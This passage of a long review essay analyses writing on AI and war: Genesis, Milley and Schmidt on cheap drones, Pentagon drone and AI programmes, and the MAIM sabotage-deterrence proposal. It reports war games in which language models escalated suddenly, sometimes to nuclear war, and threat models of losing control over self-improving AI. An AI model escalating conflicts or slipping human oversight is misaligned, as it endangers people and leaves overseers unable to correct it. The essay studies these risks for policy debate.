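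*Genesis* suggests that wars between states with advanced AI might kill fewer people, because datacentres would be more valuable targets than soldiers or land. But these wars might also be harder to end, since exhaustion and pain have usually ended wars and machines feel neither. The book compares such a machine to a chess program with no rule for when the game ends, which might play on to the last pawn.

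Ferguson's foreword to *Genesis* lists six outcomes that the authors describe, and he finds none of them attractive:

- Many rivals race because none can trust the others, and humanity loses control.
- One competitor wins, free of the checks that once guaranteed everyone else some minimum of security.
- Several superior AIs exist side by side, with none supreme.
- The companies that own AI gain enough economic, military and political power to dominate society.
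- AI has its deepest and most lasting influence through religions, not states.
- Open-source AI spreads without control, and small groups acquire systems that are inferior to the best but still powerful.

Several of these could happen together, since companies might own the coexisting AIs while weaker models spread to everyone else. In passages that Losey quotes, however, the book predicts several superior AIs rather than a single supreme one, and it is more hopeful about this than Ferguson is. It suggests that the machines might balance one another and keep the peace better than people have. "Non-human intelligence could thus manage its own emergence", it says, at least in security and geopolitics.

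Kissinger had admired the balance of power since his doctoral work on 19th-century diplomacy, and this proposal applies the same idea to machines instead of empires. It fits poorly with the rest of the chapter, because a balance requires the parties to know roughly how strong the others are, and the chapter has just argued that this would be nearly impossible. *Genesis* also predicts that people will accept a machine as an impartial mediator, as a divorcing couple might accept a human one. Yet elsewhere it warns that AI could revive a premodern habit of obeying authority without explanation, which was Kissinger's main worry in 2018. A mediator whose reasoning nobody can follow would encourage that habit.

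Their plans for human cooperation are more conventional and include a supranational body to license the facilities that produce AI and a protocol between the United States and China for managing the dangers. Reiss doubts that either would work. He asks how the body would punish violators, whether it would share AI with governments that use it for repression, and why other countries would accept permanent inferiority to two superpowers. The licensing body would also need great powers to accept outside control over a technology they consider vital, the same problem that Kissinger and Allison identified in Acheson's plan.

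### Whether people or machines should adapt

The authors think one question must define human strategy: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?"

Kissinger and his co-authors take seriously the possibility of making people more like machines. Engineers are already working on brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain's electrical signals directly to a machine, and a society might go further and breed a line of people designed to work with AI. They advise against it because humanity could split into several lines, some far more powerful than others, and people whose minds depended on AI upgrades would lose their independence (The Washington Times, 2024). They conclude that people should make the machines more like themselves while they still can.

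This raises the question of which people the machines should resemble. The authors don't believe that good and evil are self-evident or that any culture should dictate the morality of another's machines. Each country's AI would therefore learn that country's laws, religion and customs, with further adjustments for individual users. They admit that it would be unsafe to teach an AI about human beings and then hope that it respects them.

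The solution addresses only part of the danger described in the security chapter. An American AI that reflected American aims could still fight a Chinese AI that reflected Chinese ones. The more fully each AI served its own government, the more their conflicts would resemble those between the governments.

The authors would also prefer that no AGI smarter than people emerge until it is properly aligned with human values. They accept, without reconciling the two positions, that research won't stop given the money and power at stake.

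### The reviews and the case for AGI

Reiss reports that *Genesis* gives humanity a decade "at most" to get things right. This is a deadline for preparation, not a forecast of AGI, but it makes sense only if the authors expect something drastic within ten years. The book also refers to the weeks and days before the first superintelligence arrives. Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, is suspicious of this phrase because it implies that superintelligence will arrive on an identifiable day. If future systems have abilities as uneven as GPT-5's, people may well disagree for years about whether it has arrived.

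The most favorable reviews came from people interested in diplomacy and strategy. Reiss considered the book a holistic analysis and an urgent warning, and compared the mood it left him in to the months before August 1914. He knew Kissinger from working at the College of William and Mary while Kissinger was its chancellor, according to Lake Placid News' *World view the promise and the peril* (2025). Kirkus was less enthusiastic and called the book's insights "astute if often oddball".

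Trade reviewers complained that the book lacked evidence. Publishers Weekly's review of *Genesis* (2024) called it warmed-over and said its claim that machines could become sentient rested only on faith in technological progress. Library Journal's review objected that the book treats AI as an unstoppable force, soon to be beyond most people's comprehension, without persuasive or scientific arguments. McCluskey agrees with the book that AI is dangerous, but found it vague and several years out of date on current systems. He still thought it somewhat important, because Kissinger's reputation might lead politicians and generals to take the risks seriously.

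*Genesis* gives some reasons for expecting machines to surpass people. The skull limits the size of a human brain, while a computer can grow, and the book says the average AI supercomputer is already 120 million times faster than the brain. In a passage that Daniel Smith quotes in his review, also titled *Genesis*, the book adds that AI can test millions of possibilities and keep the best, and that such systems will in time draw conclusions about history, human nature and themselves, and so develop a rudimentary self-consciousness.

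The critics are right that these reasons don't establish that AGI is coming soon. A pocket calculator is much faster than a person at arithmetic but can't do other kinds of thinking. Speed and size matter only if the machine has a method that can do the whole range of human thinking, and the comparison with the brain doesn't show that it has one. Testing many possibilities doesn't imply self-consciousness either.

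The argument about security needs less proof, because governments will race if they believe that superintelligence is possible and that a rival might get it first, even if they are wrong. The predictions of suspicion, secrecy and sabotage could therefore be right even if the claims about AGI are mistaken. The ten-year deadline, however, depends entirely on how fast the technology improves.

Schmidt made a stronger case in TIME in November 2025, two years after Kissinger's death. He pointed to models trained to reason step by step, agents that carry out their own plans, and open models that give anyone with a laptop access to both. He also cited a report by Anthropic, a company he had invested in, that hackers had used its coding agent to carry out a large cyberattack with very little human work. This evidence comes from working systems and supports his fear of losing control of AI better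 than it supports any date for AGI.

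## Retired commanders on AI and war, 2023 to 2026

Several retired commanders and defence officials wrote about the wars already under way, whereas Kissinger and his co-authors imagined a conflict on the eve of superintelligence. The main text in this group is Milley and Schmidt's *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, published online in August 2024 and then in the September/October issue of Foreign Affairs. Milley and Schmidt never mention AGI. They think cheap drones and fairly simple AI could be enough to end the United States' military lead.

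### Why cheap robots would change war

Milley and Schmidt separate the nature of war from its character. Its nature, which stays the same, is that one side uses violence to impose its will on another amid fear and poor information. Its character is how, where and with what weapons armies fight, and technology changes that more than almost anything else. Their main example is the start of the Second World War. Every advanced country had tanks, aircraft and radios, but Germany combined them first and overran almost all of Europe in 18 months.

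On this account, the advantage goes to the army that reorganises itself around a new technology, whoever invented it. This argument about diffusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first state to build AGI will gain a lasting lead, since the Allies eventually copied Germany's methods and won. But Milley and Schmidt write that Germany's early edge might have proved decisive if it had also built an atomic bomb before the United States. Later authors disagree about whether AGI would be more like the tank or the bomb, a question the 2024 essay doesn't address.

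They expect ground robots to lead the first phase of any future war. The robots would scout, clear minefields, draw the enemy's first fire and expose hidden positions, and human soldiers would follow behind aerial drones. Russia had already deployed ground vehicles that launch antitank missiles and grenades, and Ukraine had used robots to evacuate casualties and dispose of explosives. These examples are weak evidence for a claim about any war. Their own discussion of Taiwan contradicts the claim, because they expect a Chinese invasion to begin at sea, where the defenders would need underwater drones and mobile mines.

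The argument about cost is stronger. A simple first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, can cost $500, and ten of them can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank. In the few months before the essay appeared, such drones accounted for more than two-thirds of the Russian tanks that Ukraine destroyed. Swarms could also exhaust a defender. Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 cost at most $100 million, while Israel and the United States spent more than $2 billion intercepting it.

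The second comparison leaves out the damage the missiles would have done, which may have been worth $2 billion to prevent. The problem is a long war, in which a defender has to keep paying twenty times what the attacker pays. Cheap weapons also help groups that could never afford an air force. Milley and Schmidt point to the Houthis in Yemen, whose attacks on ships tripled the cost of shipping from Asia to Europe, and to rebels in Myanmar who used converted commercial drones and came to control over half the country.

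### Their remedies and their warning

Milley and Schmidt think the United States still has the best AI but can't get it to its troops. The Pentagon buys weapons in ten-year cycles, which can tie it to outdated designs. Five large firms received over 30 percent of its contract money in 2022, and less than 1 percent of its contracts in 2023 went to companies backed by venture capital. Schmidt, who discloses in the essay that he has long invested in defence technology companies, wants those shares to be far more equal. He and Milley call for shorter contracts and a government scheme to support dozens of small drone makers, as Ukraine had done. They also want small, mobile units whose leaders can make important decisions without waiting for headquarters, and they suggest American special forces as a model. Such units could keep fighting if the enemy cut their communications.

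In a radio interview that month, transcribed in KSJD's *Why the US isn't ready for the wars of the future*, Schmidt said that Ukraine was improving its weapons every three to six weeks, while the Pentagon's process suited weapons that take 15 years. He asked why the military couldn't spend 5 or 10 percent of its budget on completely new things, as Google had done. Milley liked the idea but thought it would be very hard to sell, because Congress, the White House, the Pentagon and industry would all have to cooperate.

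In the essay, Milley and Schmidt also warn about AI in command. In war games, models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were more likely than human players to escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear war. Milley and Schmidt recall that in 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook light reflected off clouds for an American attack, and the officer on duty recognised the false alarm. An automated system might have nobody in his place. They therefore want American military AI to remain under human command, distinguish soldiers from civilians and be tested continuously, even if China refuses to cooperate.

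The war games tested AI as a decision maker, so they are evidence against letting a model run a crisis but provide little evidence about a drone that recognises tanks. Keeping a human in charge may also be less of a safeguard than it sounds. The essay cites a report that Israeli personnel spent about 20 seconds authorising each strike proposed by a program called Lavender, which leaves little time to check anything. In the interview, Schmidt went further and asked why a weapon should be tied to a person at all, when the person could be on the ground drinking coffee while an automated drone fought. He and Milley can hold both views only if human command means supervising machines rather than approving each shot.

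David Petraeus, the retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan and later ran the CIA, told Axios in December 2023 that he expected humans to be "on the loop rather than in the loop". He meant that a person would at some point let the machine act on its program instead of piloting it. He thought much cheaper uncrewed systems would largely replace tanks, ships and planes over time, though he still considered aircraft carriers vital.

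### Earlier versions of the argument

Milley had made much of this case alone in *Strategic Inflection Point*, which he published in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly in July 2023, while he was still chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It draws the same distinction between the nature and character of war, uses the same German example and also calls for small, dispersed units. The 2024 essay's closing point, that America must get the future less wrong than its enemies, appears there too, as a paraphrase of the historian Michael Howard.

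The remedies differ, however. In 2023 Milley treated AI as one of several changes, alongside sensors that leave armies nowhere to hide, longer-range missiles and attacks in space and cyberspace. His main proposal was a new "Joint Futures" organisation, modelled on one the US Army already had, whose leader would only prepare for later wars. He said little about who should make the weapons. Forever Wars' *Mark Milley's Last Mistake* criticises him for avoiding the crucial question of what the military would become. The criticism is partly fair, because Milley's essay lists qualities such as speed and resilience but doesn't name the ships or aircraft the services should give up to pay for change. Writing with Schmidt, he was more specific about contracts and suppliers but again named nothing to cancel.

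In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), Flournoy, who once ran policy at the Pentagon, described how the US military was already using AI to predict when aircraft would need repairs, show how one purchase would affect the rest of a budget and search thousands of hours of video for missiles and tanks. She opposed any pause in development, arguing that the mathematics and skills were too widespread to stop and that China would carry on. She thought the first military to adopt AI on a large scale would make decisions faster, keep its networks running under attack and control swarms that confuse an enemy. She compared this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but the comparison is loose because Moore's law describes decades of measurements and she gave no measurements of military advantage.

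Most of Flournoy's remedies concern staff and money. She wanted a corps of technologists, a special career path for officials who buy software, and funds that the Pentagon could move quickly from failing projects to promising ones. Otherwise, a tool that worked in 2023 might not get money from Congress until the 2025 budget. Flournoy, who had advised two of the AI companies she praises, also warned that if an AI system caused a disaster on the battlefield, soldiers would stop trusting the technology and politicians might ban it.

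She wanted the Pentagon to adopt only models whose behaviour their users and developers fully understand. That safeguard would rule out one of her own proposals, which was to train a language model on the speeches of Chinese leaders and on intelligence reports, then ask it when Xi Jinping would use force against Taiwan. Nobody fully understands how a large language model reaches such an answer, a problem Kissinger had raised in 2018.

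James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had led NATO's forces, was the only one of these former commanders to put something like superintelligence at the centre of his work, and he did so in fiction. He published the novel *2054* with the writer Elliot Ackerman in March 2024. According to Kirkus Reviews, it opens with an American president collapsing during a speech and dying, perhaps because an unknown enemy edited his genes from a distance. Rival powers then race for the Singularity, which in the book means the merging of technology and humanity. In his own summary, Ackerman calls the assassination one of the lesser consequences of a breakthrough in AI. Stavridis said in *'2054' Is a Novel of the New Atomic Bomb* (2024) that they had always planned a book about AI and added an American civil war because of events at home. The novel isn't a forecast, but it sets the race 30 years ahead, while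 Schmidt said a year later that AGI would arrive within three to five years.

### Old points, and a different ocean

The columnist Austin Bay raised most of the main objections within days of the essay's publication. His *Milley and Schmidt Consider Wars of the Future* (2024) says that the essay's main theme was not new, since American Predator drones had been hunting terrorists for more than two decades. He is right that the idea is old. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As China's Military Might Rises, the US Must Master Change* reports that Milley said in August 2021 that precision munitions and AI might give one side a decisive edge at the start of the next war. But the Predator was a large aircraft that few countries could afford. By 2024 a drone could cost $500, and militias were flying them. Milley's repetition of the idea reflects the Pentagon's failure to change more than a weakness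 in the argument, because he spent four years as the country's top officer and left with the buying system still in place.

Bay also calls it "a supposition" that autonomous weapons and algorithms will dominate future wars. Milley and Schmidt partly concede this when they write that no country had begun producing the hardware for robot weapons at scale. Bay's most substantial objection is that the US Air Force and Navy can destroy an enemy's air defences, while neither Russia nor Ukraine can destroy the other's, which helps to explain why both rely on small drones. He adds that new defences, such as microwave emitters, may make drones less effective.

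The American war against Iran in 2026 partly tested this. Scharre (2026), a defence analyst, calls it the country's first taste of a new era, in which cheap drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups hit American forces well behind the front. The United States also used a cheap attack drone, LUCAS, which is a copy of Iran's Shahed. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026) reports that Pentagon leaders called LUCAS indispensable. A strong air force evidently doesn't protect bases from cheap drones, so Bay's objection is stronger against the claim that drones will replace jets than against the claim that America was unprepared to defend itself.

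Distance is a bigger problem for anyone applying Ukraine's lessons to the Pacific. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, while a small attack drone flies perhaps 15. Milley and Schmidt recognise this and say that Taiwan's allies must adapt the weapons used in Ukraine, with aerial drones that can stay up longer over open water. They still think unmanned systems may be the only way to hit enough landing craft in the short time available. Flournoy similarly argued that large numbers of cheap systems could partly make up for the United States having to fight far from home. But a drone that crosses an ocean or finds targets under water needs a bigger engine, more fuel and better sensors, which all raise its price. The figure of $500 therefore supports their case for Ukraine but is almost no help in assessing Taiwan.

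Other critics doubt that technology decides wars at all. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) accepts unmanned weapons but warns against using them to justify having fewer troops, because a country that does so might be shocked by the human cost when war comes. The Nation (2026) lists earlier technologies that were supposed to bring victory, from the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam to precision strikes in Iraq and Afghanistan, and notes that the United States failed to achieve its aims in all three wars. Milley and Schmidt agree that technology won't change the nature of war, but their recommendations are all about how to fight.

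### Jack Shanahan and the demand for proof

Of the retired officers, Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general, has the most direct experience of military AI. CNAS's *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare* (2026) describes him as the founding director of both Project Maven, an early Pentagon AI project, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* (2025), written for Schmidt's SCSP, he wants the Pentagon to move faster. He thinks it is unprepared for a battle involving thousands of crewed and autonomous machines, some of which would act without human intervention.

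He differs from the others in how much he wants the Pentagon to prove before it uses AI weapons. He argues that no advanced AI weapon should be used for the first time in combat, and that commanders must know whether they can recall or disable a weapon after launch. He wants the whole system tested, including the people who operate it, because a machine that works when tested alone may fail when a tired operator misreads it. He also worries that large numbers of connected systems could behave in ways that no single one would, and he shares NSCAI's fear that fast machines could escalate a crisis before people can step in.

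Shanahan expects the gains to be temporary because one side will build autonomous weapons, the other will find ways to deceive them, and the first will respond. He therefore tells the Pentagon not to plan for "autonomy dominance", directly answering Flournoy's hope that the first large-scale adopter would pull far ahead. The history of past weapons mostly supports him, including the tank tactics in Milley's favourite example.

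Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan has mixed views on AI. CNAS's July 2025 podcast *Defense's AI Integration* presents him as challenging the idea of an AI arms race, yet two months later he wrote that the world's militaries were racing to combine AI with autonomy. During the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, in which autonomous weapons were a sticking point, he said that no current language model belonged in a fully lethal autonomous weapon and called the suggestion "ludicrous". Marcus's *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions* reprints the comment, along with Shanahan's doubt that AI will cause human extinction, which Shanahan admits may reflect a failure of his own imagination.

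An Army War College commentary, *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (2025), gives some support for his caution. Wilcox and Pfaff examined Donovan, a generative AI system for military planning, and found it weak at calculation and at reasoning about geography, both of which planners need constantly. Models have improved greatly since then, but the finding shows why a fluent answer isn't enough for a staff officer. In *A retired general's warning* (2026), Robert Dees, a retired Army major general, raises a separate concern, arguing that America can't compete in AI with technology it doesn't control.

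Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, is one of the few in this group who addressed AGI directly. In a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he criticised the national security establishment for adapting slowly and warned against relying on a future "messianic" AGI. Officials who expect AGI to solve everything in three years have little reason to fix procurement now.

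### What the Pentagon has done since

The second Trump administration adopted much of the argument about cheap drones. In July 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that drone dominance was "a process race as much as a technological race", according to his department. The Drone Dominance Program that followed has $1.1 billion to spend over two years and resembles the scheme that Milley and Schmidt wanted. Manufacturers compete in trials called Gauntlets, where military operators fly the drones, and the Pentagon orders from the best. The four rounds are about six months apart. Owen West, who runs the programme, told the Senate that each round is independent, so new companies can enter later.

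The Pentagon invited 25 companies to the first round of its Drone Dominance program in February 2026 and planned to order 30,000 drones. By June it had ordered 20,000, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Roblin (2026) reports in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that manufacturers couldn't get enough parts to deliver on time. Harper (2026) writes in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that all 11 models in the second round's long-distance test flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in the first round had reached 10. The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 more, and over 200,000 in total by 2027.

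American drones remain expensive. DefenseScoop (2026) reports a first-round price of $5,000 each, with a goal of less than $2,000 by the end, while the Pentagon estimates that Ukraine pays between $500 and $1,500. Even at $5,000, ten drones cost a two-hundredth as much as a $10 million tank, so the basic argument still holds. Speed is a greater weakness. A new round every six months is far quicker than a ten-year contract but much slower than Ukraine's three to six weeks.

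The programme is also small relative to the rest of the budget. The Pentagon awards more than $400 billion in contracts a year, so even if the whole $1.1 billion went to new firms, their share would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point. The Pentagon also continues to fund costly platforms. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* notes that the 2026 budget request sought another $1.1 billion for a single type of pilotless warship, up to 200 feet long, and that the services are developing pilotless jets at tens of millions of dollars each. Some of these craft suit the Pacific better than small drones do, but buying them isn't the shift to large numbers of cheap weapons that Milley and Schmidt described.

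Defence against drones has received more attention than their essay gave it. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports deliveries worth about $782 million to American forces in the Middle East in 2026. More than 24,000 of the items were counter-drone systems, and about 1,300 were attack drones. In 2024 Schmidt asked how the United States would deal with a thousand cheap drones over one of its bases, and the Pentagon has evidently taken the question seriously.

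The military has adopted AI software quickly too. McSpadden (2025), a retired Air Force intelligence officer, records that Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that runs on Google's Gemini, in December 2025. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every minute and a half. Many analysts can work at once, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target, but it raises the same concern as Israel's 20-second approvals. Shanahan distinguishes weapons that act alone from systems that advise people, so his objection to language models in autonomous weapons doesn't cover this use, but the distinction matters less if the people have no time to disagree.

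On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, which would spread robotic systems across all the services. Oliverio reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) that the command is meant to fix a buying system that can't keep up with technology. The plan is closer to Milley's 2023 proposal than to anything in the 2024 essay, since it would make one senior officer responsible for changing how the whole military fights. The Pentagon wants to open the command by October 2027 but needs congressional approval, according to Weeks in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

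## The deterrence proposal of March 2025: mutual assured AI malfunction

Seven months after his essay with Milley on cheap drones, Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks and Wang. The paper argues that a state racing to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation could keep every state from racing. It calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

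In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast from later that month, Hendrycks explained why he published the proposal then. Models trained to reason step by step were improving fast, and he thought AI might become a much bigger political issue by the middle of the year. He wanted officials to have a plan ready when that happened. China had also nearly caught up, so he no longer thought the United States could count on outcompeting it.

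### Why rivals would try to stop a project

The argument starts from a dilemma, summarised in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then dominate every other state, or lose control, in which case the AI could endanger everyone. Rivals suffer in both cases, so they have reason to stop the project without first deciding which outcome is more likely. The argument applies even to a government that finds talk of runaway machines absurd, because a rival could still command one, and to an ally that trusts Washington's intentions but still has to worry about an accident.

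The authors call the danger from a controlled superintelligence a strategic monopoly. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that announced the paper, Hendrycks describes this as complete power to shape the world's fate. He concedes that it would probably require defeating nuclear deterrence, which he calls a high bar. The owner of a superintelligence would have to find a rival's hidden submarines and mobile launchers, and might also need a missile defence to stop missiles from any it missed. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasise the pace of invention more than any particular weapon, because a rival that learned to counter one new weapon would soon face another.

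Nobody can test this premise in advance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney think that nuclear powers could probably protect their arsenals well enough to keep the ability to retaliate. But the case for sabotage requires only that a rival's leaders think deterrence might fail and are unwilling to take that risk.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed published in Time alongside the paper, asks Americans to imagine that Beijing is ahead and close to a superintelligence that can improve itself. It argues that Washington might then reasonably threaten cyberattacks on Chinese datacentres, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond in the same way to an American lead.

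A rival has less to fear when the gap between the two countries is small, since neither would have a monopoly if both had equally good superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney point out that from 2022 to 2025 AI improved at a manageable pace, with China only about six months behind. In a comment on their article, a defender of the proposal replied that a lag of a few months could still become a large gap in ability if progress suddenly sped up.

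### How an intelligence recursion would work

The authors expect such a jump to come from an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems would choose and run experiments and design their successors without people. If tasks could be divided perfectly, the paper's 10,000 AI researchers, each 100 times as fast as a person, would do as much work as a million people. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers.

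"Superintelligence Strategy" supposes that a million researchers would make progress only ten times faster, not thousands of times. The low figure is sensible because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and a large model takes time to train no matter who designed it.

Even a tenfold speed-up could turn a short lead into a long one. Suppose a rival is three months behind when the recursion begins and continues at the old pace. A year later the leader has made ten years' worth of progress and the rival one, so the gap has grown from three months to more than nine years. If the rival instead starts its own recursion three months after the leader, the gap stops growing at two and a half years' worth of progress, which might or might not be enough to decide a war. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on whether the rival can start its own recursion, so Kahl and Mitre's point about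 China's closeness and the argument from recursion can both be partly right.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that a recursion could end in a loss of control, because humans would barely oversee AI systems that were designing their own successors. Hendrycks said on the podcast that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he called the three most cited AI researchers, all think this could happen. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even the allies of a state that began a recursion would have good reason for alarm.

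They also treat a recursion, in which a large fleet of AI systems does research on its own, as a redline, a threshold that should bring a response if a state crosses it. They reject "AGI" as a redline because the term is too vacuous to shape anyone's expectations, which is fair given how many definitions are in use. A recursion is at least a specific activity that spies could look for. But rivals would have to notice it and act before it produced superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give them months or years to do so. If a recursion took only days to produce superintelligence, as one of their critics suggests, it would be useless as a redline, and states would have to pick an earlier one.

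### The strategies the authors reject

The authors consider three other policies. One is a hands-off strategy, in which the government would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. They argue that this is neither a credible nor a coherent national security policy, since it would do nothing to keep dangerous systems from terrorists.

A moratorium would halt development before some dangerous threshold. The authors doubt that states would comply, because the most hazardous abilities are the ones armed forces want. Neither side could check for secret work by the other, so each would suspect the other of continuing and would continue itself. The authors conclude that a treaty needs a threat of force behind it. Their position leaves room for a treaty later, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would accept a halt only if they could detect and stop violations.

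Under a monopoly strategy, a single project would try to get superintelligence before anyone else. One version is an international laboratory, which the authors say has interested few policymakers. The other is an American Manhattan Project for AI, which a congressional commission had proposed. The authors picture this project as a desert compound full of chips and top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. Satellites would find it easily, and China would be unlikely to wait for the result.

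They draw the outcomes of such a project as a branching diagram. For the United States to dominate, China must refrain from sabotage, the American project must stay ahead of China's, its staff must keep control of the recursion, and the resulting AI must produce a superweapon. If each of these had a 70 percent chance, the chance of all four would be about 24 percent. The other branches end in a Chinese victory, a dangerous escalation or human extinction. In one of them, America outpaces China and keeps control of its AI but gets no superweapon, and Beijing treats the attempt itself as a severe provocation.

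The diagram is a good argument against assuming that a race would end in victory. It is less useful for judging how likely escalation is, because that depends on how seriously China's leaders would take a threat they had never seen before.

The authors call their plan the Multipolar Strategy. It combines deterrence between the great powers with keeping dangerous AI from terrorists (nonproliferation) and strengthening the country's economy and armed forces (competitiveness).

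### From espionage to open attack

The authors use "maiming attack" for any attack on a rival's AI project, and they arrange the possibilities as an escalation ladder, from mild to severe:

1. Espionage shows a state what its rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage quietly spoils an AI's training, so that the finished system disappoints its makers.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt datacentres or the power plants that supply them.
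4. Physical strikes destroy some of those sites.
5. Wider hostilities include attacks on many datacentres, or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

They hope states would rarely need to go past the third step. They say physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and they want governments to get better at cyberattacks partly so that missiles remain a last resort. Their model for the second step is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

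Covert sabotage is the safest step diplomatically, but an odd basis for deterrence. Large training runs often go wrong on their own, so a company might mistake an attack for a bug, fix what it could and try again. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state can fear sabotage in general without knowing who caused any particular failure. That is true once the state believes sabotage is common. Until then, an unnoticed attack can delay a project but can't deter anyone, and the attacks obvious enough to serve as a warning are the most likely to start a wider conflict.

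### Why the authors think nobody could protect a project

Deterrence would fail if a state could make its project safe from attack. The authors say that no current defence can protect a datacentre above ground from manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles. A government could build underground instead, but construction would take three to five times as long, adding several years, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer in a bunker would be hard, and enlarging the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult.

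A bunker wouldn't stop insiders or hackers, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They could also threaten something else the owner valued. Hendrycks thinks that protecting American laboratories against a determined superpower would take many years. Companies would have to put their staff through security clearances and would lose many of their best foreign researchers, which would shrink the lead they were trying to protect.

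These arguments are strong for the AI of 2025, which companies trained in a few enormous buildings with lax security. They would be much weaker if researchers learned to train leading models on fewer chips, or on chips scattered across many sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* partly anticipates this, saying that inspections could help if AI development becomes less centralised.

A partial improvement in security might be worse than none. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could rely only on the threat of missiles. A government worried about a rival's AI would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

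### Whether MAIM already exists

The authors present MAIM as the default situation, not just a policy they favor. Spying on and sabotaging a rival's AI project are fairly easy, so any state that seeks a monopoly must already assume that others will interfere. On this view, deterrence requires only a shared recognition of the danger, not long treaty negotiations.

A threat of sabotage deters only states that know about it. Hendrycks said on the podcast that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think the idea was yet on China's radar. The Time op-ed likewise says that MAIM will "become the default regime" as nations recognize the possibility. In March 2025, states had the means to sabotage one another's AI, but little suggests that fear of sabotage was restraining any of them, so MAIM itself probably did not exist yet.

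Wildeford and Delaney complain that the authors never make clear whether they are predicting this standoff or recommending it. The defender who replied to them agreed that the paper could have been clearer, and distinguished two claims. The descriptive claim is that states can cripple large AI projects and would want to if a rival seemed about to pull far ahead. The normative claim is that states should preserve this shared vulnerability even as technology makes projects easier to hide or protect. A reader who wants the United States to escape its vulnerability as soon as it can could accept the first claim and reject the second.

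The wording has also shifted. The summary Hendrycks posted in March said states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects. By September, he and Khoja wrote that capable nations would probably threaten to do so. The difference matters because deterrence has failed if a state has to carry out its threat.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

The authors compare the present to the early Cold War, when nuclear deterrence seemed to follow from having the weapons but still took deliberate work to maintain. They want each side to know the other's escalation ladder in advance. If a government knows that a limited cyberattack is a response to one particular project, it is less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a war.

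"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes building large datacentres far from cities. Hendrycks compares this to the nuclear idea of city avoidance, under which the superpowers came to aim weapons at each other's military bases instead of their populations. Cutting the power to an isolated datacentre would disrupt the AI project but affect few people outside it. If the datacentre shared a power plant with a city, the attack could also leave hospitals and homes without electricity, and the victim would have a much stronger reason to retaliate.

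Transparency would help states tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. Most datacentres run ordinary services for consumers, and nobody gains from attacking them by mistake. The threat of sabotage gives each state some leverage to demand inspections. The authors cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to photograph military sites. They also suggest that AI could inspect a project's code on the spot and report only whether the project was following the rules, so the owner wouldn't have to reveal its secrets to a foreign inspector. They admit this is speculative.

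The most unusual request in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that states leave their own AI projects exposed to attack. The idea comes from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither would feel pressed to strike first. A fortified datacentre could create the same pressure, since rivals might conclude that they had to act before it opened. Even rumours of one could cause alarm, so the paper proposes that states formally agree not to build them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue for the opposite approach of making the AI industry more resilient.

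The analogy with 1972 is good on the danger of defences but weaker on enforcement. Missile defences need large radars and launchers with one obvious purpose. Better locks, more careful hiring and stronger software would protect an AI project from sabotage by rivals, but they also keep out thieves and terrorists, so no government could promise to do without them.

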